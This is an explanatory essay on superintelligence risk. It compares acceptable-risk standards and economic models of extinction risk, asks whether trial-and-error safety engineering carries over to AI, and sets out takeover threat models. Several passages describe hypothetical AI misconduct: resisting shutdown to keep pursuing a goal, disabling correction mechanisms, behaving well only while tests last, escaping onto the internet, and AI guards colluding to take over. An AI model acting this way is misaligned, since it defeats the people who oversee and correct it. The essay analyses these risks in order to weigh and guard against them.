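The airliner and reactor standards must be compared more carefully because they are rates. If all airliners of one type fly a total of 50 million hours, a failure with odds of one in a billion per hour has about a 5 per cent chance of happening at some point. Four hundred reactors that only just met the nuclear goal would have about one damaged core every 25 years. People tolerate a fair chance of such an accident somewhere because each one does limited harm and engineers can make changes afterwards.

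To turn the 10 per cent into a rate, someone has to choose a period. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 1 per cent a year, or 1.2 in a million per hour. That is roughly 100 times the nuclear goal and 1,200 times the aviation standard. Spread over a century, both ratios would be about ten times lower. The same 10 per cent can therefore be a hundred times the accepted level or tens of thousands of times, depending mostly on the choice of unit. These ratios also don't account for the number of deaths. An airliner carries a few hundred people, so a danger to eight billion ought to meet a much stricter standard.

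Anyone who believes the risk is 10 per cent can therefore say with confidence that it breaks every standard regulators use, while a sceptic who puts it at one in a trillion can accept the same standards and see no problem.

Some people name the highest risk of extinction from AI that they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent. He thinks humanity faces so many other threats that the hope of AI's help justifies that much risk. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits.

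He also warns that such a limit has to cover the whole enterprise rather than one product at a time. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each rival's model too. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives much stricter results. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Some philosophers also count future generations. With Nick Bostrom's cautious estimate of ten million billion future people, the same risk amounts to 10 billion deaths. Häggström sympathizes with this reasoning but considers it unnecessary when people now alive are in danger. He also doubts that anyone should follow such calculations blindly, because decision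 theorists still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to derive a limit from what people gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* for every year that society runs it, with a yearly chance *δ* of ending humanity. Society chooses how long to run it. One more year brings extra consumption, but risks everything that life is worth. The best plan is to continue until

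*v* = *g*/*δ*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by economists' usual estimates and an average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. As they grow richer they have more to lose and less need of further goods, so they become less willing to gamble.

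How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, with no upper limit. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three.

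When *γ* is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. *v* reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent. When *γ* is 3, the total risk is 2 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the system on. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up". Doubling an invented number cuts the period of use from forty years to zero, which is a good reason not to treat any of these results as a forecast.

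In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the technology. He also lets AI lengthen lives by cutting the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Curvature of utility (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
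|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption is worth little extra danger, because people are already fairly near the ceiling. Longer lives make a much greater difference. Jones explains that they are "in the same units" as extinction because both change a person's chance of being alive next year, so a gain from one directly offsets a loss from the other. In his simplest illustration, everyone lives for a fixed number of years and AI doubles it. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing would then accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

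Greater concern for future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent in the case of infinite consumption with *γ* at 2. It rises above 90 per cent if AI also lengthens lives, because future people would live longer too.

Jones acknowledges that his calculation treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people feel the first is worse, and that this feeling could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. The argument from scope rests on the same feeling. His figures therefore describe what people should accept if scope had no importance of its own, and nobody can use them to show that it has none.

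The model also includes only two options, adopting AI or refusing it. Houlden added a third, making AI safer first, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions that led to no pause in the original.

### The hunter-gatherers' world

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to turn out well, denies that the stakes are new. He argues that a band of hunter-gatherers twelve thousand years ago would have been right to see farming as a threat to everything that mattered to them. Their own people and customs were their whole world, and farming brought war, slavery and the replacement of populations. Entire cultures disappeared. Yet the human species continued, and Barnett is glad that farming prevailed.

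He thinks that people now make the hunter-gatherers' mistake on a larger scale when they equate the end of humanity with the end of the world. AI systems will be a new class of sapient beings, in his view, and most of the friendships, discoveries and joys of the future will be theirs. He predicts peaceful coexistence, and he would consider a violent end a terrible tragedy. But he is willing to lose the world he knows in exchange for progress. (His separate argument, that a pause on AI would be like a pause on electricity in 1880, concerns the cost of a ban.)

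By Barnett's own account, farming destroyed the hunter-gatherers' world without their consent, and much of the benefit went to other people's descendants. If they could have foreseen and stopped it, they would have had excellent reasons to do so. People alive today are in the hunter-gatherers' position, but Barnett judges the change from the position of the farmers' descendants, who naturally approve of it.

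Some hunter-gatherers took up farming, but many others lived beyond its reach for thousands of years, and their descendants can still say what was lost. Human extinction would leave no such people. Barnett would answer that AI systems would carry on, but this assumes that their lives would be worth caring about, and nobody knows whether a machine can feel anything. A system that had killed everyone in pursuit of a goal its makers never intended would not necessarily value friendship or joy. Anyone relying on AI successors therefore has a strong reason to make sure they would be worthy before taking the risk.

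Even if AI systems were worthy of moral concern, humans would still be worthy of it too. Most people think that conquering and destroying whole peoples was a crime, whatever the conquerors went on to build.

Barnett's argument has force against those who count the loss of future generations. If happy digital beings filled the future instead of humans, the loss would be much smaller than ten million billion lives. But the deaths of eight billion people who never agreed to the gamble would be just as bad.

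### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom argues nearly the opposite, since he considers only the people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

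His first calculation is simple. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. A superintelligence with the right goals might cure ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

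That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff falls to 33 per cent. Bostrom later assumes that people value distant years less than near ones, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. With that rate, the cutoff in the 1,400-year calculation falls to about 44 per cent.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research is making the technology less dangerous. Each year of delay reduces the risk from AI, but people go on dying of other causes. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By his formula, the best plan is to wait a little over nine years, until the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk starts below 19 per cent and research proceeds at the same rate, the best plan is not to wait at all. Adding discounting, a better quality of life and some aversion to risk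 changes the answers, but the delay stays under ten years in most cases.

In a more elaborate version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom says none of this is a policy recommendation. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and adds that he set aside the analysis that includes future generations and may never do it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which half of the problem to publish first.

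Häggström also objects, more fundamentally, that Bostrom never discusses consent and assumes that people chiefly want more and better years for themselves. Häggström expects that an average person would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. People want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, and a sum of life-years leaves out most of that.

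The surgery comparison has the same weakness. A heart patient, like the man in the four gambles who stakes only himself, chooses the operation, risks only his own life and goes to a surgeon who has operated on others before. Building superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people at once, many of them healthy children, and nobody has done it before. Bostrom himself shows that their interests conflict, since the old and the sick gain from haste while the young and healthy do better to wait. He argues that extra concern for the worst off favours haste, but no date could suit everybody, and nobody could opt out.

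The calculation also measures a risk to everyone by its average outcome, as Jones's does. Bostrom notes that the chance of doom in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Read that way, a project certain to kill 96 of every 100 people would pass his first test, because the survivors' life expectancy of 1,400 years would raise the average to 56. Almost nobody would call that an improvement, and Bostrom does not claim that it is. The 97 per cent figure shows how much risk maximising average life expectancy would allow, which is a reason to have other aims as well.

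Fewer people would also die during a delay than Bostrom's main model implies. He represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which for eight billion people means 200 million deaths a year. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to 62 million a year. Most people's highest risk of death is decades away, so the model overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of about three.

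The largest disagreement, though, is over whose survival counts. Individuals lose a lot from delay, because people are dying all the time. For humanity as a whole, the only drawback is the risk that something else destroys the species first. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. In Bostrom's basic model, by contrast, a year's delay has to reduce a 10 per cent risk by more than two percentage points. Concern for the species therefore supports much longer delays, but not endless ones. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

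Bostrom is right that refusing superintelligence would not keep everyone safe. People who would restrict it have to count the patients it might have cured, and their best hope of reducing that number is medicine developed without it. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing, whether from ordinary research or specialised AI, would justify a much longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could postpone superintelligence for 50 years at a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait carries now.

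## Whether the usual way of making technology safe would work

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers guessed at causes and made changes, and the fleet went back into service in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

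Government engineers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall. Each flight had strained the metal, most of all at the corners, until it cracked. De Havilland strengthened the cabin and changed the windows, and its rivals also learned from the findings.

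De Havilland had tested for this before the crashes, and a section of cabin had survived thousands more pressure cycles in the laboratory than either lost aircraft had flown. But engineers had first put that section under unusually high pressure to prove its strength. This toughened the metal at the corners, so the section lasted longer than the cabins that carried passengers.

People made most technology safe more or less by trial and error. When something failed, they found out why and changed the design. This works only if someone is left to investigate, they can find the cause, and they have time to act before the same fault does more harm. People who want to restrict superintelligence doubt that any of these conditions would hold.

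### When nobody is left to investigate

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for risks to the whole species, because there is no chance to learn from the error. People's habits and institutions for handling danger grew out of repeated events such as epidemics, car accidents and wars. He wanted foresight instead, along with a willingness to take preventive action and bear its costs. He also expected markets to supply too little prevention, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

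Superintelligence belongs to a small class of dangers that threaten so many people and leave no chance to learn from a fatal error. When Bostrom ranked the sudden ways in which humanity might end, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Suppose each use of a technology has a 1 per cent chance of failure. If a failure kills a few hundred people, 100 uses will cause one disaster on average, which investigators can then study. If a failure kills everyone, humanity survives only if all 100 uses succeed, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

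This sum assumes that each use carries the same independent risk. If each safe use taught people enough to cut the risk of the next one by a tenth, the chance of surviving 100 uses would be about 90 per cent. Alternatively, the 1 per cent might reflect uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether a design has a flaw that would be fatal on the first use. Surviving that use would then rule out the flaw, and the chance of surviving all 100 would be 99 per cent. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much people can learn without a fatal failure.

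A first critical try is the first occasion on which a system could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe if its design is wrong. The existence of such occasions proves little by itself. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. Anyone who drank poisoned water could not learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith says the situation is different when there is some reason to think failure reasonably likely. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the history of engineering as that reason.

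### Space probes

Chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares superintelligence with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Its online supplement, *A Cursed Problem*, defines aligning a superintelligence as getting useful work from it reliably and without catastrophe.

Engineers cannot physically reach a space probe after launch. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) develops the comparison with two American missions to Mars. Viking 1 could receive new software by radio, so its engineers seemed to have a way to repair it. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so they could no longer send a correction.

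In 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes, could test in vacuum chambers and understood the physics very well. But no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of weightlessness, just as de Havilland's test had not reproduced what an ordinary cabin goes through in service.

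Developers would also be unable to reach a superintelligence that had escaped their control. They might plan to correct it later by retraining it or switching it off, but this plan has the same weakness as Viking's radio link, because a system with the wrong goals might disable the machinery needed to correct it. Yudkowsky compares such safeguards to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up without removing its weight.

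The comparison helps Yudkowsky less in other ways. Viking 1 was the first American craft to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years, though NASA had planned for 90 days. So careful people can evidently get something very hard right at the first attempt. NASA also flew most of Mars Observer's instruments again on later orbiters, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the loss was final only for the mission and the people who had staked their careers on it. Developers can run an AI system repeatedly before they release it, while NASA could not fly Mars Observer to Mars for practice.

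### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors can go wrong faster than people can respond. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which split other atoms. The power stays level if every 1,000 neutrons lead to exactly 1,000 in the next generation, and grows if they lead to slightly more.

People can control this growth because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge late, some of them nearly a minute after the rest. As long as each generation exceeds the last by less than about that fraction, growth depends on the late neutrons, which slows it enough for operators to adjust the reactor. If the excess rises above about 0.65 per cent, the reaction can run away without the late neutrons, and the power can double several times in a second.

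At Chernobyl in 1986, operators preparing a safety test had brought a reactor into an unstable state. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods with graphite tips began to enter the core, and the graphite at first sped up the reaction. The reactor exploded within seconds.

AI systems that help build better AI systems might form a feedback loop like the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Developers could then go from a system they can control to one they can't before they noticed. Physicists can calculate and measure the threshold in a reactor, but nobody has measured one for AI or shown that a sharp one exists. If progress is gradual, the danger of sudden acceleration is much smaller.

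Soviet engineers also learned from Chernobyl. They changed the fuel and control rods in other reactors of the same design, and some of these ran for decades afterwards. But part of the comparison holds even without a feedback loop. An emergency measure that nobody has tried under real emergency conditions can make things worse, whether it is a control rod or an off switch for a superintelligence.

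### Computer security

In computer security, attackers search for flaws. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet, partly through a small service for looking up who was using a computer. The service set aside room for 512 characters of input but didn't check the length. The worm sent more than that, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address of the computer's next instructions. The service could have handled millions of ordinary requests without revealing the fault. Testing with normal inputs measures how often a flaw appears by accident, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can trigger it every time.

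Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would act as an attacker, searching for a situation its makers had not covered. If they are right, a perfect record over a million routine tasks would be poor evidence of safety.

This comparison assumes that the system's goals are wrong, which is part of what its proponents have to prove. A system that shared its developers' goals would have no reason to look for a way out. Developers also have advantages that most security teams lack. They can copy the potential attacker, run the copies through thousands of staged break-ins, and erase their memory after each attempt. But a sufficiently capable system might work out that the break-ins were staged and behave well until the tests ended.

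Computer security also depends more than almost any other field on fixing things after they go wrong. Companies patch their software when somebody breaks into it or reports a flaw. If they had only one chance to make each program flawless, they would release much less software.

### Systems that nobody designed part by part

The Comet's investigators could trace a crash to the corner of an opening because an engineer had designed that opening, and another engineer could design a better one. Nobody designs the parts of a neural network in this way. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the general layout, and then a training program repeatedly makes slight changes to the network's billions of numbers so that its output scores better. Developers don't decide what each number will do, and they usually can't work it out by looking at the numbers.

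If a network misbehaves, its developers normally train it on more examples and check whether the behaviour has stopped. Even if it has stopped in the situations they check, it may continue in different ones. Researchers can recognise some of what happens inside these networks, but they understand far too little to find a fault the way an engineer can find a crack in metal.

Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists or, more politely, early metallurgists, who had recipes that worked but did not know why. He thinks good engineers stay safe by knowing what they cannot do. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops ageing, however careful the procedures, because science has no good theory of what such a virus would be like. Careful procedures help make a sound idea work, but he thinks nobody has a sound idea for a safe superintelligence.

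People have often made things safe before they understood them. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat. Many boilers burst, and engineers learned from the explosions to use better valves, thicker plates and regular inspections. Learning from accidents is tolerable when the accidents are local. An irreversible risk is tolerable when the theory is good, as it was when physicists calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The developers of a superintelligence would have only poor theory to rely on, and an accident might kill everyone.

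*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy for present systems, there is still a large risk of extinction if the methods fail to carry over to a superintelligence.

### The gap between safe tests and the real one

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger changes once some AI system could win a conflict with humanity. Until then, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing them. After that point, a system that could win must never try to. Developers therefore need methods that will work on such a system, but they can experiment only on the weaker ones that come before it.

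In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler explains why there might be no second chance to align a superintelligence. A misaligned one might escape onto the internet and copy itself, and nobody could then unplug it. Adler concludes that building a superintelligence would be safe only if its developers were completely certain that alignment would succeed on the first attempt. Engineers are never completely certain, so this standard amounts to a permanent ban. Requiring a very low probability of failure would be more reasonable, although nobody can yet show that the probability is that low either.

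The same gap arises with people. Yudkowsky observes that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion. Even if they are no cleverer when given the billion, they can see that it is worth stealing. Similarly, a system that could not defeat humanity has no reason to try, so its good behaviour is little evidence that a system able to do so would also behave well.

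Banks trust employees with billions of dollars, but they rely only partly on having judged anyone's character correctly. They also promote staff over many years, divide authority so that no one person can move all the money, and audit the accounts. These safeguards work fairly well, and when they fail the bank usually survives. They are a good model for controlling AI systems as long as the auditors are at least as capable as those they audit.

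Yudkowsky's other historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building along its borders in 1929. The French expected the forests of the Ardennes to delay an invasion for at least three days and probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. France had fought many battles before and during the invasion, but it had only one attempt at the war as a whole. Similarly, a company can try many times to make a good shoe but has only one chance to survive as a business.

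He also mentions that French commanders had ignored war games in which the Germans might get through the Ardennes, so France had a warning from a harmless test. This supports the idea that experiments on weaker AI systems could reveal the important dangers in time, but it also suggests that those in charge might not act on the results.

### How much can weaker systems teach?

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to align the first critical system correctly, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims.

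Yudkowsky replies that he never made the second claim. He says people do learn from weaker systems, as NASA learned from earlier probes, but may still not learn enough. This answers the charge logically, but his argument now depends on how much people would learn compared with what they need to know, which none of his examples can establish. Mars Observer shows that even extensive knowledge can fall slightly short, but not how far short the developers of a superintelligence would fall.

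The alignment researcher Sam Marks makes this complaint in a comment under the essay. He thinks each level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that working with systems at the previous level can substantially reduce that chance. People can study how the weaker systems go wrong, strengthen the world's defences, and use the weaker systems themselves to do safety research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the systems resemble the next ones. The process repeats until either a catastrophe happens or people have a generation of AI systems they can trust to manage the rest.

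Marks's picture resembles the arithmetic of repeated uses, with each use reducing the risk of the next. The pace of development also matters, because a longer interval between generations leaves more time for the work that reduces the risk. Someone can accept all of this and want a slower pace, while someone who expects little reduction at any pace will prefer a ban. In the comments on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of the case against superintelligence, one reader asks whether three years of work with nearly human-level systems would change the conclusion. After the Comet's second crash, the airliner took more than three years to return to regular passenger service, in 1958, even though its engineers knew what they were looking for.

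Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that such a sharp gap makes most sense if AI improves very suddenly. If it improves gradually, each system would be only a little more capable than one that people had already studied. An optimist in the comments under *Sharp Left Turn discourse* similarly argues that developers learn from each generation and correct what they find missing before they train the next, so they never have to take a dangerously large leap. The commenter concedes that recursive self-improvement could invalidate this argument, and would like such self-improvement to be banned. Someone who replied compares the optimist's reasoning to concluding that something will never happen because it has not happened yet.

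Yudkowsky answers that gradual change can still end in disaster. German battalions crossed the French border one after another, and Mars Observer travelled toward Mars gradually and was still lost. Gradual progress helps only if people have time to notice a problem, understand it and fix it before the next step. He is right that gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, but his examples don't refute the fact that smaller steps make the last safe system more likely to resemble the first dangerous one.

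Carlsmith asks whether AI systems ever need to be able to take power from nearly all humans. He distinguishes four situations in which they could do so.

| What the AI systems could do | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One system takes over without help from any other | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with each system |
| Several systems take over by working together | Rely less on AI to guard against AI, and stop the systems from coordinating |
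| Several systems seek power separately within a short time, and together they overwhelm people | Hardest of the four to prevent, since blocking communication between systems is not enough |
| Several systems seek power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

People might avoid the first situation, and Carlsmith thinks they should try. But the obvious way to restrain superintelligent hackers is to use other superintelligent AIs as guards, and the guards and hackers might win if they joined forces. Simpler programs, tools that people can check themselves, and defences that are easier to hold than to attack could all reduce the dependence on AI guards. Carlsmith still expects that, if development continues unchecked, some group of AI systems will eventually be able to take over by cooperating, and he says people may not know when the first critical try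 is happening.

Yudkowsky thinks it is hopeless to try to balance several superintelligences against one another, because the machines could negotiate a bargain that served all of them and left humans out. He compares the idea to hoping that several poisons will neutralise each other. Carlsmith's version of the idea is more careful, since it does not assume the balance would last. Either way, a plan to prevent any system from winning must work before anyone can test it against a superintelligence.

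Carlsmith also points to the moon landing as a complex technical task that people got right the first time. NASA did this by rehearsing in less dangerous situations that were similar enough to be informative. Apollo 10 flew the lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months before Apollo 11 landed. Three astronauts had already died in a fire during a ground test, which led NASA to redesign the spacecraft. Although the landing was a first try, it followed a long process of trial and error. Unlike the moon, a superintelligent AI could notice a rehearsal and change its behaviour, so Apollo is better evidence that such preparation can work in general than that it can work for superintelligence.

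Critics of the book are right that "only one try" does not establish a high chance of failure. But the people who want to build superintelligence bear the heavier burden of proof, because they need to learn enough from weaker systems and would expose everyone else to the result if they were mistaken.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful and hard to give up. In their model, every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's capability.

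The paper's example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without one makes a future disaster a little less likely. By the paper's updating rule, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × *L*

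where *N* and *O* are what it would produce in a year with the new technology and the old. On the other side, *μ* is the current belief that there will be a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which one would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector would then be trapped. *L* is the total loss from being trapped, with future years discounted:

*L* = *O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *G*)

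Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* and *G* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and *δ* is the yearly damage as a multiple of what the new technology produces. The first part of *L* is the output the sector could have had by going back to the old technology. The second is the damage minus the output of the new technology, which the sector is stuck with.

Acemoglu and Lensman set *λ* at 5 per cent and *η* at a half, so *μλη* begins at 0.5 per cent a year. In a sector where damage would be three times output, with *r* at 4 per cent, *g* at 2 per cent and *G* at 2.6 per cent, *L* starts at about 193 years of the sector's output. Half a per cent of that is nearly a year's output. Because a more productive technology would also do more damage, the new one would have to produce more than four times as much as the old one immediately to be worth the risk. In the example it starts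 out no more productive, so the sector should wait about 35 years. The safest sectors should start after about 18 years, and the whole economy reaches full adoption after roughly 40.

If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent a year instead, the safest sectors should start sooner, but full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. This is partly because the damage grows with the technology's capability, and partly because losing a few years at the beginning matters little when the technology will be enormously valuable for a very long time. Faster growth slows full adoption only when the damage would exceed the benefit. Where the potential damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

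Private companies will adopt a new technology too early if other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors, since AI-generated disinformation could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the harm it is expected to do to others. Where that is impractical, they suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved relatively safe, and letting the other sectors choose whether to use it.

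These measures are well short of a ban, and parts of the model count against one. The model assumes that society learns as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology. If people instead learn about harms only through use, waiting teaches them nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification and grant that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors first.

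In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans argues for running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing AI. In a paper on the best rate of AI adoption, Gans (2024) also warns that legal uncertainty can deter inventors. He cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it seemed that product liability law might extend to their suppliers. The experiments Gans proposes are ordinary trial and error on a smaller scale, and they are a good way to learn about any AI system whose worst failure people would survive.

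Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits superintelligence less well than it fits chatbots in schools or AI in banking. In the model, the economy survives a disaster, and half the affected sectors return to the old technology. The model subtracts the damage from output, which Acemoglu and Lensman note may be wrong for existential risk. It also assumes that the new technology does no harm until a sector adopts it, so the technology can keep improving in the laboratory while sectors wait to adopt it. If a superintelligence could escape during testing, as Adler fears, slow adoption would not prevent the harm.

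## A machine with goals that outperforms people at everything

In 1978 the smallpox virus escaped, almost certainly from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above. Health officials traced and vaccinated several hundred people who might have caught it. Parker's mother was the only other person to fall ill, and she survived. The virus did nothing to obstruct the officials because it could not know they were trying to stop it.

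Some people think superintelligence differs in kind from other dangerous inventions and would be much harder to contain if it escaped. They argue that it would pursue goals, outperform people in every field, do research that leads to better AI, and be far more capable than anyone trying to control it. Reactors, viruses and chess programs each resemble it in some way, but none has all four properties.

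### Acting toward goals

A system pursues a goal if it chooses actions that it expects to achieve the goal. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness to do this. Suppose an agent's job is to keep a website online, and engineers plan to shut the agent down for repairs. If the agent foresees the shutdown and expects the website to fail while the agent is off, preventing the shutdown serves its goal.

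The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, since a system can rarely achieve its goal after people have switched it off or given it a different one. Money and computing power are also useful for most purposes. Researchers call this tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps "instrumental convergence". Tan (2026) writes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a superintelligent system might rationally gather resources without limit, even if that meant taking everything people own.

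An overheating reactor may be very hard to stop, but once operators find a way to cool it, it does not try to get around them. A virus can seem to fight back over months, because variants that evade a vaccine spread faster than the rest, but it cannot foresee next year's vaccine. A chess program does plan ahead against its opponent's best replies, but its goal concerns only the position on the board, so it does not consider that someone might unplug it.

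A machine with goals can therefore oppose the people trying to correct it. Engineers repairing a reactor have to understand the fault, but if a system has the wrong goals, they may also have to outwit it. People have always had to outwit enemy armies and criminals, but having to outwit a technology would be new.

AI systems have goals to different degrees. A language model that answers a single question hardly needs any, but an agent that works unsupervised for days has to keep working toward some result. Customers want agents that finish long jobs by themselves, so companies have a strong commercial reason to build the more goal-directed systems, which are the more worrying kind.

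### Better in every field

When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people lost their superiority only at chess. They could still have switched the machine off, sued its makers or changed the rules of the match. People who control a narrow system rely on all the things it can't do. A virus may kill millions, but it can't read the plans for a vaccination campaign or spread false rumours about the vaccine, and a nuclear reactor can't bribe an inspector. A superintelligence could do such things better than any person, and people would have no advantage left to use in controlling it.

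A system might not need to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, picked out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities that matter most in a system that might not follow human intentions. How hard a machine is to contain could depend more on these three abilities than on its skill at mathematics, for example. The usual definition of superintelligence covers the extreme case, and the danger probably increases gradually as systems approach it.

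### Research, including research on AI

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes, argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

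This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Most discussion of it is about speed, but in *When AI Builds Itself*, engineering87 (2026) calls speed "the boring risk" and worries more that the loop could pass errors from one system to the next. If a system with slightly wrong goals trained its successor, the successor might inherit the fault or make it worse, and fewer people would be checking each new generation.

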